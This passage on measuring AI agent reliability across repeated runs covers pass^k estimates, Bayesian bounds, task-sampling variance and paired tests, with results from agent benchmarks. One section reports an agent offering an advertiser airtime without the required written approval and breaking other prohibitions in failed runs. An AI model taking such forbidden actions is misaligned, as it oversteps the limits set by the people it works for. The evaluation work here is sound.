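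*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates descriptions into SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems, and revises each translation in response to the errors that a checker finds. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 translations passed the checker. After revision, all 604 did. The 95% lower bound on the success probability is therefore about 99.5% for a single new case, and 5% for the next 604 cases all passing. Because the 604 cases were different combinations of prompt and model, these bounds apply to new cases drawn from the same mixture, not to repeats of any one case. They also cover only what the checker tests.

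### A Bayesian prediction

The 5% figure is a worst case, calculated from the lowest success probability that the test does not rule out, so it may seem too pessimistic after thousands of successes. A Bayesian calculation instead averages over all possible values of p, giving more weight to those that fit the results better.

It needs a prior, which is a distribution that represents what the evaluator believes about p before the test. The uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in n runs, the updated distribution of p is a Beta distribution with a = c + 1 and b = n − c + 1. As in the work of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, it describes uncertainty about a single success probability. The earlier product formula for the average of p^k then gives the probability that the next k runs all succeed:

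(c + 1)/(n + 2) × (c + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (c + k)/(n + k + 1)

For eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, the product is 17.0%, very close to the plug-in estimate and nowhere near 2.2%.

If all n runs succeeded, almost everything cancels and the probability becomes

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

For one more run, this probability of success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successful runs the chance of a failure on the eleventh is 1/12, or 8.3%. For another n runs, the probability that all of them succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is always slightly more than one half.

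| Clean runs, n | 95% lower bound on p | 95% lower bound on R_n | Bayesian chance that the next run succeeds | Bayesian chance that the next n runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 5% | 91.7% | 52.4% |
| 59 | 0.950 | 5% | 98.4% | 50.4% |
| 299 | 0.990 | 5% | 99.7% | 50.1% |

The two columns for n more runs are compatible, because one gives a Bayesian estimate and the other gives a bound. The estimate is a better basis for a bet, and the bound is better for a guarantee. Neither approaches certainty as n grows, because n is the number of future runs as well as past ones.

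The Bayesian estimate depends on the prior. A Beta prior with a = b = 0.5, another common choice when nothing particular is known in advance, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After ten clean runs, it gives a 71% chance of another ten successes, compared with 52% under the uniform prior. Evaluators who publish a Bayesian figure should state the prior. scorio uses the uniform prior by default. In the library's own example, two tasks with three and four successes in five runs each have an average Bayesian estimate of 0.446 for k = 2, compared with an unbiased estimate of 0.45. The library restricts both calculations to k of at most n, although the Bayesian formula also works for larger k.

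### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers met this limit long before anyone tested AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long period without failure shows about a program. They measured time instead of counting runs and assumed a constant failure rate. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of surviving a further time t after a time t_0 without failure is

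t_0 / (t_0 + t)

Setting t equal to t_0 gives a probability of one half, the continuous version of (n + 1)/(2n + 1). An observer must therefore see a program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work was prompted by very strict requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

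A Bayesian can exceed the limit by starting with a strong prior. However, Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed it at the start. They considered whether a good development method could justify such a belief. If the method's previous n products all met the requirement, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2) under a uniform prior. This is well below 1 when n is small, as it usually is.

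Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treated each input as an independent run and calculated how long it would take to test a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a program just met that requirement, a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

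The number of inputs is an obstacle, as well as the strict target. At ten inputs a second, a program handles 360,000 of them during one flight. Butler and Finelli also calculated that testing would take only 16 days for a program that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They thought this case had little relevance to flight control, but it resembles many uses of AI agents. A company that wants a weekly report to succeed all year needs 52 successes in a row. About 1,480 test runs without a failure would show a 90% chance of that with 95% confidence, and many copies of the agent can do those runs at once. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day would need about 28,400 runs without a failure to show the same for a single day.

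These calculations assume that nobody changes the agent during the test. But developers respond to a failure by fixing its cause, and the fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that testers have to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix before they can be confident that it is at least as reliable as before. They also found diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. Large faults tend to appear early, and each later repair removes a rarer one. If developers rewrite an AI agent's instructions or replace its model after a failure, the earlier successes belong to a different agent, and the count of clean runs has to restart at zero.

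## Uncertainty over a set of tasks and comparison of two agents

An agent's score on a benchmark is an average over the benchmark's tasks. The score would change if someone repeated the evaluation, because the runs would go differently, and it would also change if the benchmark had a different set of tasks of the same kind. Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of uncertainty depends on what the score is supposed to describe.

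### This benchmark or tasks like it

A company that wants to automate 20 recurring jobs can test an agent on exactly those jobs. Because no other tasks matter to it, the company can measure the agent's average success rate as precisely as it likes by adding runs. Most benchmarks, though, represent a larger population of tasks. People read a score on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, for example, as information about customer service in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a "super-population" of questions that nobody ever sees in full.

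The two targets can lead to different conclusions from the same results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that always give the same answers, one of them right on 50 of 100 questions and the other on 52. The second model is certainly better on these 100 questions. But either score would typically change by about five on another 100 questions, so a lead of two is weak evidence of which model is better in general. Wang considers the fixed target appropriate only in unusual cases, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public. The fixed target is appropriate more often for agents, since many businesses have a fixed list of jobs.

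Treating the tasks as a random draw is also an assumption, because benchmark designers choose them deliberately. Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative selection.

### The variance of an average over tasks

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs the agent n times on each, with all runs independent. The estimate of pass^1 is the average of the M observed success rates. By the law of total variance, its variance is the sum of two parts, one from variation between runs of the same task and one from variation between tasks.

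With the tasks fixed, each observed success rate c/n has variance p(1 − p)/n. The average of M such rates has variance V_runs/(n × M) from the runs alone, where V_runs is the average of p(1 − p) over the task mix.

With the run noise removed, the score is simply the average of the M success probabilities. If V_tasks is the variance of p over the task mix, this average varies from one draw of tasks to another with variance V_tasks/M. Adding the two parts gives

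Variance of the pass^1 estimate = V_tasks/M + V_runs/(n × M)

More runs per task shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both. For a fixed benchmark the first part disappears. (V_tasks and V_runs are the two differences from the earlier section on the task mix, pass^2 − (pass^1)^2 and pass^1 − pass^2.)

Miller works through the case in which p is uniform between 0 and 1, so that V_tasks is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

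The same argument works for pass^k, with p^k in place of p. The variance of p^k over the task mix is pass^(2k) − (pass^k)^2. For the run noise, take the exact single-task variance of the unbiased estimate from the previous section and average it over the mix. Then

Variance of the pass^k estimate = (variance of p^k + average single-task variance)/M

The table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, for 100 tasks with the uniform mix, where the true pass^1 is 50% and the true pass^5 is 16.7%.

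| Runs per task | pass^1, these 100 tasks | pass^1, population | pass^5, these 100 tasks | pass^5, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.5 |

With five runs per task, run noise makes up 29% of the population variance for pass^1 and 55% for pass^5, so the first few extra runs help pass^5 more. After 20 runs, neither estimate improves much unless the evaluator adds tasks.

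### What goes wrong when runs count as tasks

Pooling all n × M runs and using the ordinary formula for a success rate can make the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu show this with simulated results for 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn from the uniform distribution and 20 runs per task. The agent's average was 0.4825. When they kept each task's runs together, the standard error was 0.073, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. When they treated the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks, the standard error was 0.025, which gives an interval of about 0.43 to 0.53.

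The pooled standard error of 0.025, which is far too small for the population of tasks, is also slightly too large for the fixed benchmark. If only these 20 tasks matter, the standard error is 0.020.

For the population, pooling makes the variance too small by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where ρ = V_tasks/(V_tasks + V_runs)

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same randomly picked task, and it is 1/3 for the uniform mix. The pooled standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.7 with 20 runs per task, and by a factor of almost six with 100. This understatement grows as runs per task increase, because the pooled interval keeps narrowing while the number of tasks stays at 20.

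### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap draws new samples from the data already collected to estimate how much a score would vary. The evaluator draws M tasks from the benchmark with replacement, so some tasks may appear more than once and others not at all. All n runs of each task stay together. The evaluator then recalculates pass^k, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

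*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) applies this method to 15 tasks with five runs each, using 10,000 draws. Intervals calculated from single attempts were typically about 1.5 times narrower, and the study rejects them for that reason.

Resampling the runs within each task as well is unnecessary. Run noise already contributes to the differences between tasks' observed results, so resampling the runs would count that noise twice. For pass^k, resampling would also put copies of the same run into a group, which is the cause of the plug-in estimate's upward bias.

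A simple average over tasks doesn't need the bootstrap. Its standard error is the standard deviation of C(c,k)/C(n,k) across the M tasks, divided by √M. Miller recommends the equivalent formula for average scores and considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated.

Both methods assume that the tasks are independent, but often they aren't. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects the standard deviation of the score on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of the same school math problems. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at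 random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Resampling whole templates or repositories is the natural remedy, but it works badly when there are few of them. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals made this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. Intervals from a single repository never contained it, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% for average success, but reached only 76% for pass@16 in the most concentrated design. Qiu concludes that intervals for k above 1 need a separately validated correction. Likewise, a correction that works for pass^1 may not work for pass^8.

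### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also covered the true value too rarely, because a small sample contains too little of the variation that the bootstrap is meant to reproduce.

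As with a single task, the interval shrinks to a point if every result is the same. This can easily happen with pass^k, for example when a weak agent never completes all k runs on any task.

When n equals k, each task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on every run and 0 otherwise. The estimate of pass^k is then the proportion of the M independent tasks that score 1, so the evaluator can use the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for such proportions. If an agent succeeds on every run of all 20 tasks in a benchmark, the 95% Wilson interval for pass^k is 84% to 100%, whereas the normal interval has zero width at 100%.

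With more than k runs per task, the results are no longer a set of zeros and ones. Bowyer and colleagues' model for grouped questions, such as several about one passage of text, also suits runs grouped by task. Each group's success probability comes from a Beta distribution with a = dθ and b = d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall average and d controls how alike the groups are. A Bayesian calculation finds which values of θ and d fit the results. Of the methods they compared on grouped questions, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size, but the comparison favoured it because they had generated the test data from the same model. For each plausible pair of θ and d, the earlier formula for the Beta distribution gives a value of pass^k, and the spread of those values gives an interval. The forecast relies on the Beta form, which can miss a small group of unusual tasks.

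Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, take a different Bayesian approach, which the scorio library implements. They give each question its own uniform prior, so a question with c successes in n runs has an estimated success probability of m = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The overall estimate is the average of m, with variance

σ² = (1/M²) × Σ m(1 − m)/(n + 3), summed over the M questions

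Two models can be compared by dividing the difference between their estimates by the combined uncertainty, √(σ_A² + σ_B²). If the result is below 1.645, the models are treated as tied. One simulation had 30 questions and two models with true averages of 0.608 and 0.621. After 80 runs per question, the ranking was correct about 84% of the time. It took 199 runs per question, or almost 6,000 runs per model, to reach 95%.

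σ² falls to zero as n grows, which shows that the method is for a fixed benchmark. Those 6,000 runs would establish which model is better on the 30 questions and leave open which is better on others like them.

Hariri and colleagues also found that rankings by average success stabilized after fewer runs than rankings by pass@k or pass^k. But their reference ranking was itself based on average success, so a pass^k ranking that correctly differed from it, as in the earlier example of two agents changing places, would count as an error. The finding is a good reason to use average success when that is what matters, but not to replace pass^k when a job has to succeed every time.

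### How to split a budget

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 1,000 runs. For pass^1, run noise contributes V_runs/1,000 to the variance however the evaluator divides the runs among tasks. The other part of the variance, V_tasks/M, falls with every extra task. If adding tasks requires no extra resources, the best plan is therefore 1,000 tasks with one run each.

That plan gives no unbiased estimate of pass^k for k above 1, because such an estimate needs at least k runs per task. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for several ways of allocating the 1,000 runs. The last column assumes that every task has the same success probability.

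| Tasks × runs | pass^1, uniform mix | pass^5, uniform mix | pass^5, p = 0.8 on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 | not available | not available |
| 200 × 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 100 × 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 50 × 20 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

With the uniform mix, the evaluator should run each task five times, the minimum, and use the remaining runs to add tasks. If the tasks are all alike, more runs per task are better, because new tasks add no new information and a larger n gives many more groups of five. For real agents, the mix is usually closer to uniform or even more divided between easy and impossible tasks, so the advice to favour more tasks generally holds for pass^k too.

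In practice a new task can cost far more than a run, since someone has to write it, build its environment and check its grader. If a task costs T and a run costs R, the best number of runs per task for pass^1 is

n = √((V_runs × T)/(V_tasks × R))

With the uniform mix and a task that costs as much as 50 runs, this gives ten runs per task.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task and then calculate the standard error of the average difference. Some of the variation between tasks cancels, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. The variance of the difference in pass^1 is

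(variance of p_A − p_B + (V_runs,A + V_runs,B)/n)/M

where p_A and p_B are the two agents' success probabilities on a task. The first term is small if they find the same tasks hard.

*TraceDance* (2026), which builds agent tests from records of real use, shows how much pairing can matter. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% overall (interval 28.7% to 38.2%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3% (interval 24.8% to 34.0%). These intervals overlap, and if the two scores were independent, the interval for the difference would be about 4 points plus or minus 7. The paired interval for the difference runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, which excludes zero, so checking whether the separate intervals overlap is a poor test of whether two agents differ.

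Wang measured both kinds of noise over a very large number of model pairs and found that, in paired comparisons, run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. An evaluator with a fixed set of tasks can therefore gain a lot from extra runs. Without pairing, two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems from the Codex paper, for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

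Even with pairing, small improvements are hard to confirm. *Mid-Harness* (2026) reports on an addition to command-line agents, tested with six models on 98 tasks with three runs each. The average success rate rose for all six models, but the paired interval excluded zero for only two.

For changes in repeated-run success, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use two paired tests. McNemar's test looks only at whether all n runs of a task succeeded. Let g be the number of tasks that gain this status under the new setting and l the number that lose it. Tasks whose status stays the same drop out. If the new setting makes no difference, each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so g − l has a variance of about g + l, and the test statistic is

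χ² = (g − l)²/(g + l)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test subtracts the old number of successes from the new one for each task and discards the zeros. It ranks the remaining differences by absolute value, giving tied differences the average of their ranks. The statistic W is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences. If the setting has no effect, W should be near half the sum of all the ranks.

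Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks three times each, before and after a change to its instructions.

| Successes before → after | Tasks | Difference | Effect on "all three succeeded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 3 | 5 | 0 | none |
| 0 → 0 | 4 | 0 | none |
| 2 → 3 | 3 | +1 | gained |
| 3 → 2 | 1 | −1 | lost |
| 1 → 2 | 3 | +1 | none |
| 0 → 1 | 2 | +1 | none |
| 0 → 2 | 2 | +2 | none |

The average success rate rises from 45% to 63%, and the share of tasks with three successes from 30% to 40%. For McNemar's test, g is 3 and l is 1, so χ² = 4/4 = 1, which is far from significant.

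The Wilcoxon test uses the 11 nonzero differences. Nine have size 1 and share the average rank of 5, and two have size 2 and share the average rank of 10.5. Eight of the smaller differences and both larger ones are positive, so W = 8 × 5 + 2 × 10.5 = 61 out of a possible 66. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a result at least this extreme in either direction would have a probability of about 1%.

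The tests give different results because they measure different things. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe the Wilcoxon test as a way to detect gradual gains in consistency. A task that goes from two successes to three has become more consistent, but one that goes from none to one has become less consistent, since its runs previously all had the same outcome. In this example, seven of the ten improved tasks still have fewer than three successes. The Wilcoxon result is therefore good evidence that the agent succeeds more often, but weak evidence that it has become more dependable.

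The cut-off of 3.84 is too lenient when few tasks change status. If four tasks change and all improve, χ² is 4, which looks significant, but four fair coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. In an exact calculation, six is the smallest number of changes in the same direction, with none in the other, that reaches the 5% level.

### Changes that nobody caused

A task with a success probability of 0.8 has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 of succeeding three times out of three. If an evaluator runs two identical batches of three, the chance that the task has this status in one batch and not in the other is

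2 × 0.512 × 0.488 ≈ 0.50

In a benchmark with 100 such tasks, about 50 would change status even though the agent had not changed. Gains and losses would balance on average, but their difference, g − l, would have a standard deviation of about 7, so only a net change of 14 or more tasks would be significant. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.85 on every task would increase the number of tasks with three successes by about ten on average, and McNemar's test would fail to detect that improvement about two times in three.

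When the same agent is evaluated twice with three runs per task, a task's result is most likely to change if its success probability is near 0.8. Tasks that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail seldom change. Over a whole task mix, the expected share that changes is 2 × (pass^k − pass^(2k)), which is 21% for the uniform mix and about one task in eight for the Beta distribution that matched the desktop agent running on GPT-5. A list of tasks that a new version "fixed" or "broke" will therefore include many that it neither fixed nor broke.

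The problem is worse if a developer reruns only the failures. Of the tasks with p = 0.8 that did not succeed on all three runs the first time, 51% will succeed on all three the next time, even if the agent hasn't changed. To avoid mistaking this for progress, the developer has to rerun all the tasks with both versions of the agent.

### How far rankings survive

To test a ranking, the evaluator can recalculate it for every bootstrap sample and see how much each agent's rank changes. *TraceDance* does this for nine models by resampling its 107 benchmarks 5,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the samples. The next four models scored between 27.2% and 29.3%, and their 95% rank intervals all lay within second to fifth place. The intervals of the last four all lay within sixth to ninth. The data therefore support dividing the models into three groups, but the order within the lower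 two groups is mostly chance.

*DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents that trace the causes of data problems, reached a similar result with seven models and 896 runs. It resampled the 13 environments the tasks came from and found that the top and bottom of the ranking were stable, while adjacent models in the middle overlapped.

Testing every pair of agents in a ranking increases the chance of finding a false difference. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, tests at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. An evaluator who tests every pair therefore needs a stricter significance threshold for each test.

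A ranking can also be repeatable and still be about the wrong thing. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks, including nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in different harnesses. They measure how reliable a ranking is by the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. On the nine benchmarks this share was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. (A share close to 1 is compatible with ties between neighbours, because it depends on the whole spread from the weakest system to the strongest.)

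The low figures arise because a harness can suit one model better than another. For M tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

S/(S + A/M + B/h + E/(M × h))

where S is the variance between models, A measures how much their relative strengths vary from task to task, B how much they vary from harness to harness, and E is the remaining noise. More tasks reduce A/M and the last term but leave B/h untouched, just as more runs leave V_tasks/M untouched. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of these rankings by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would go from 0.148 to 0.153.

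Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of ranking models across many kinds of agent work from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, whereas running about 14 tasks from each would cost roughly $8,100 and reach 0.71. These are projections from a statistical model that assumes a balanced design, with every model tested equally often under every condition, which the actual data didn't have.

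Hardy and colleagues had few repeated runs of the same model, harness and task, so their results concern average success. A ranking by pass^k must be checked separately, with at least k runs per task and pass^k recalculated in every bootstrap sample. It may be less stable than a ranking by pass^1 from the same runs, particularly when each task has only k runs, because a single failure then reduces an agent's score on that task to zero.

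## What repeated runs of real agents have shown

Researchers who run agents repeatedly on the same tasks keep finding a gap between success on one run and success on every run. The gap has ranged from about 10 percentage points to more than 40, depending on the agent, the tasks and the number of runs.

### How large the gap is

Thinkingbox, the set of simulated business workflows, has the longest series of repeats. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of its 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of its runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, succeeded on 57.4% of its runs but completed only 13.4% of the tasks all 20 times.

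Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight coding models on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model ten times per issue in every combination of two harnesses and two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in all. Using the unbiased estimate, Devstral-2 had a pass^1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. DeepSWE-preview, a Qwen model with further training on coding, had a pass^1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

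Results are similar for office work. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) test agents on a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with another language model playing the agent's colleagues. They ran 20 combinations of model and reasoning effort three times on each of 100 tasks. The best, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. Of the 94 tasks on which all three of its runs were graded, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% and all three times on 50.0%.

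| Study | Agent | pass^1 | k | Succeeded on all k runs | (pass^1)^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 13.4% | under 0.01% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Barres and colleagues | Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 3 | 50.0% | 32% |

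Every measured rate of success on all k runs is well above the average single-run success rate raised to the power k, as you would expect when some tasks are much easier for the agents than others.

The rows are not a ranking, since k and the tasks differ. The office tasks include only those that at least one of four models had failed at least once, so the 50% would probably be higher on an ordinary sample of office work. Grading errors, on the other hand, inflate the figure. Human reviewers checked 150 runs and disagreed with the language model that graded them on eight, all of which the model had passed and the reviewers failed. The 95% interval for the 50% figure, 40.4% to 59.6%, allows for chance variation in which tasks were included, but not for the selection of harder tasks or the grading errors.

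### Two versions of pass^20

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi K3. This is the plug-in estimate, the average over tasks of (c/20)^20, where c is the number of successes in 20 runs. The unbiased estimate is 13.4%. Li and colleagues prefer the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one is zero for every task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. But the plug-in estimate counts a task with 19 successes as 0.36 of a task, although the agent failed on it once. They also publish the number of tasks with 20 successes, so anyone can calculate the unbiased estimate.

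| Model | pass^1 | Reported pass^20 | Always succeeded | Mixed results | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 81.9% | 10.7% |

The row for Claude Opus 5 probably gives the share of tasks with a perfect record, while the other rows give the plug-in estimate. Its reported pass^20 is exactly that share, 241/507, or 47.5%. The plug-in estimate would have been 47.6% if just one of the 160 tasks with mixed results had 19 successes, and it is unlikely that none did. If the rows do differ in this way, the published comparison of 47.5% with 17.6% mixes two methods, and the fair comparison is 47.5% with 13.4%.

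### Similar averages, different reliability

On Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra swap rank as k rises, like the two imaginary agents in an earlier section. GPT-5.4 is seven points ahead on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra completes 45.6% of the tasks all 20 times, compared with 25.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra either always succeeds or always fails on three quarters of the tasks. GPT-5.4 does so on only a third, and it succeeds at least once on many more tasks than GPT-6 Astra. A company that could identify the tasks GPT-6 Astra completes every time would do better with that model. One that can check results and try again would do better with GPT-5.4, or with Kimi K3, which succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, more than any other model.

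*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests 11 models on auditing work with eight runs per task, provides whole curves.

| k | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 66% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 60% | 56% | 21% | 17% |
| 3 | 54% | 49% | 18% | 11% |
| 4 | 50% | 44% | 17% | 7% |
| 6 | 46% | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| 8 | 44% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average (first row), but GLM-5.2's curve is flat from about k = 4, which means that it almost never fails on roughly a sixth of the tasks. Kimi K3's figure falls by about 40% with each extra run. An agent with a success probability of 0.6 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest would produce nearly the same curve as Kimi K3 (30%, 18%, 11%, 6%, 2% and 1% for the same values of k). So Kimi K3 doesn't seem to be reliable on any group of auditing tasks.

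Differences like these are convincing only when there are enough tasks. In *Bank-World* (2026), which has 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each, a Claude Opus model completed six tasks all eight times and a Gemini model completed none. Gemini nevertheless succeeded at least once on 19 tasks, two more than Opus. The 95% Wilson intervals for the share of tasks completed every time are 11% to 43% for Opus and 0% to 13% for Gemini, so they overlap slightly despite the six-task difference. A Grok model completed one task all eight times, but this is almost no evidence that it is more reliable than Gemini, which had a higher pass^2 (24% to Grok's 16%).

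### What the failed runs look like

Most failed runs on Thinkingbox would pass a less careful check. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one call meant to change the database and had then closed the conversation properly, without leaving a question open. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. But in 78% of the failed runs a database field had the wrong value, and in 43% the agent had left a change that nobody had asked for.

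This matters for the choice between pass@k and pass^k, because an owner can only retry failures that someone notices. A retry also starts with the database as the failed run left it.

In office work, some failures can't be undone. One task that Barres and colleagues designed puts the agent in charge of a television schedule on a day when a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. The agent must not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. Astra 6.2 passed every check in one run. In the other two it offered airtime without approval, and in one of those it later tried to take the offer back. Pass@3 still counts the task as solved, because it requires only one success in three runs.

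Astra 6.2 passed some runs and failed others on 32 tasks, and on 16 of them it did something it was required not to do in at least one failed run. Across all models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but 69.7% of those that depended on relationships with other people, such as whose approval the agent needed. In nine models tested at two levels of reasoning effort, the higher level reduced failures to take a required action by 30% but failures to avoid a prohibited action by only 10%.

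### Temperature zero

If random sampling caused most of the gap, setting the temperature to zero should nearly close it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each coding agent on the whole benchmark ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at zero. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between repeats, both in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
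|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

At temperature zero, the standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in two. Ten repeats determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so this is weak evidence that the setting makes scores less stable, but there is no sign of the large reduction people might expect. Temperature zero can also lower the scores themselves, and DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

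By the earlier formulas, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a fixed set of 500 tasks implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11. Averaged over tasks, two runs of the same task therefore end differently about 22% of the time, but the overall score hardly changes because the gains and losses mostly cancel. Of the 12 configurations, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero benefited most from five attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five was 24.9 points higher than its chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

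Setting the temperature to zero makes two runs diverge later. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. Both positions are very early in a run of thousands of tokens.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three small models that operate a desktop computer. They ran each model three times on 361 *OSWorld* tasks, first with ordinary sampling and then at temperature zero, with the batch-independent software mentioned earlier. In another setting, they had the model write a plan from the first screenshot and gave it the same plan in every run. The last column shows the net change from ordinary sampling in the number of tasks completed all three times, and an asterisk marks a change significant at the 5% level.

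| Model | Setting | pass^1 | pass^3 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary sampling | 32.9% | 22.2% | |
| | Deterministic | 29.3% | 16.6% | −20* |
| | Deterministic, fixed plan | 31.3% | 21.9% | −1 |
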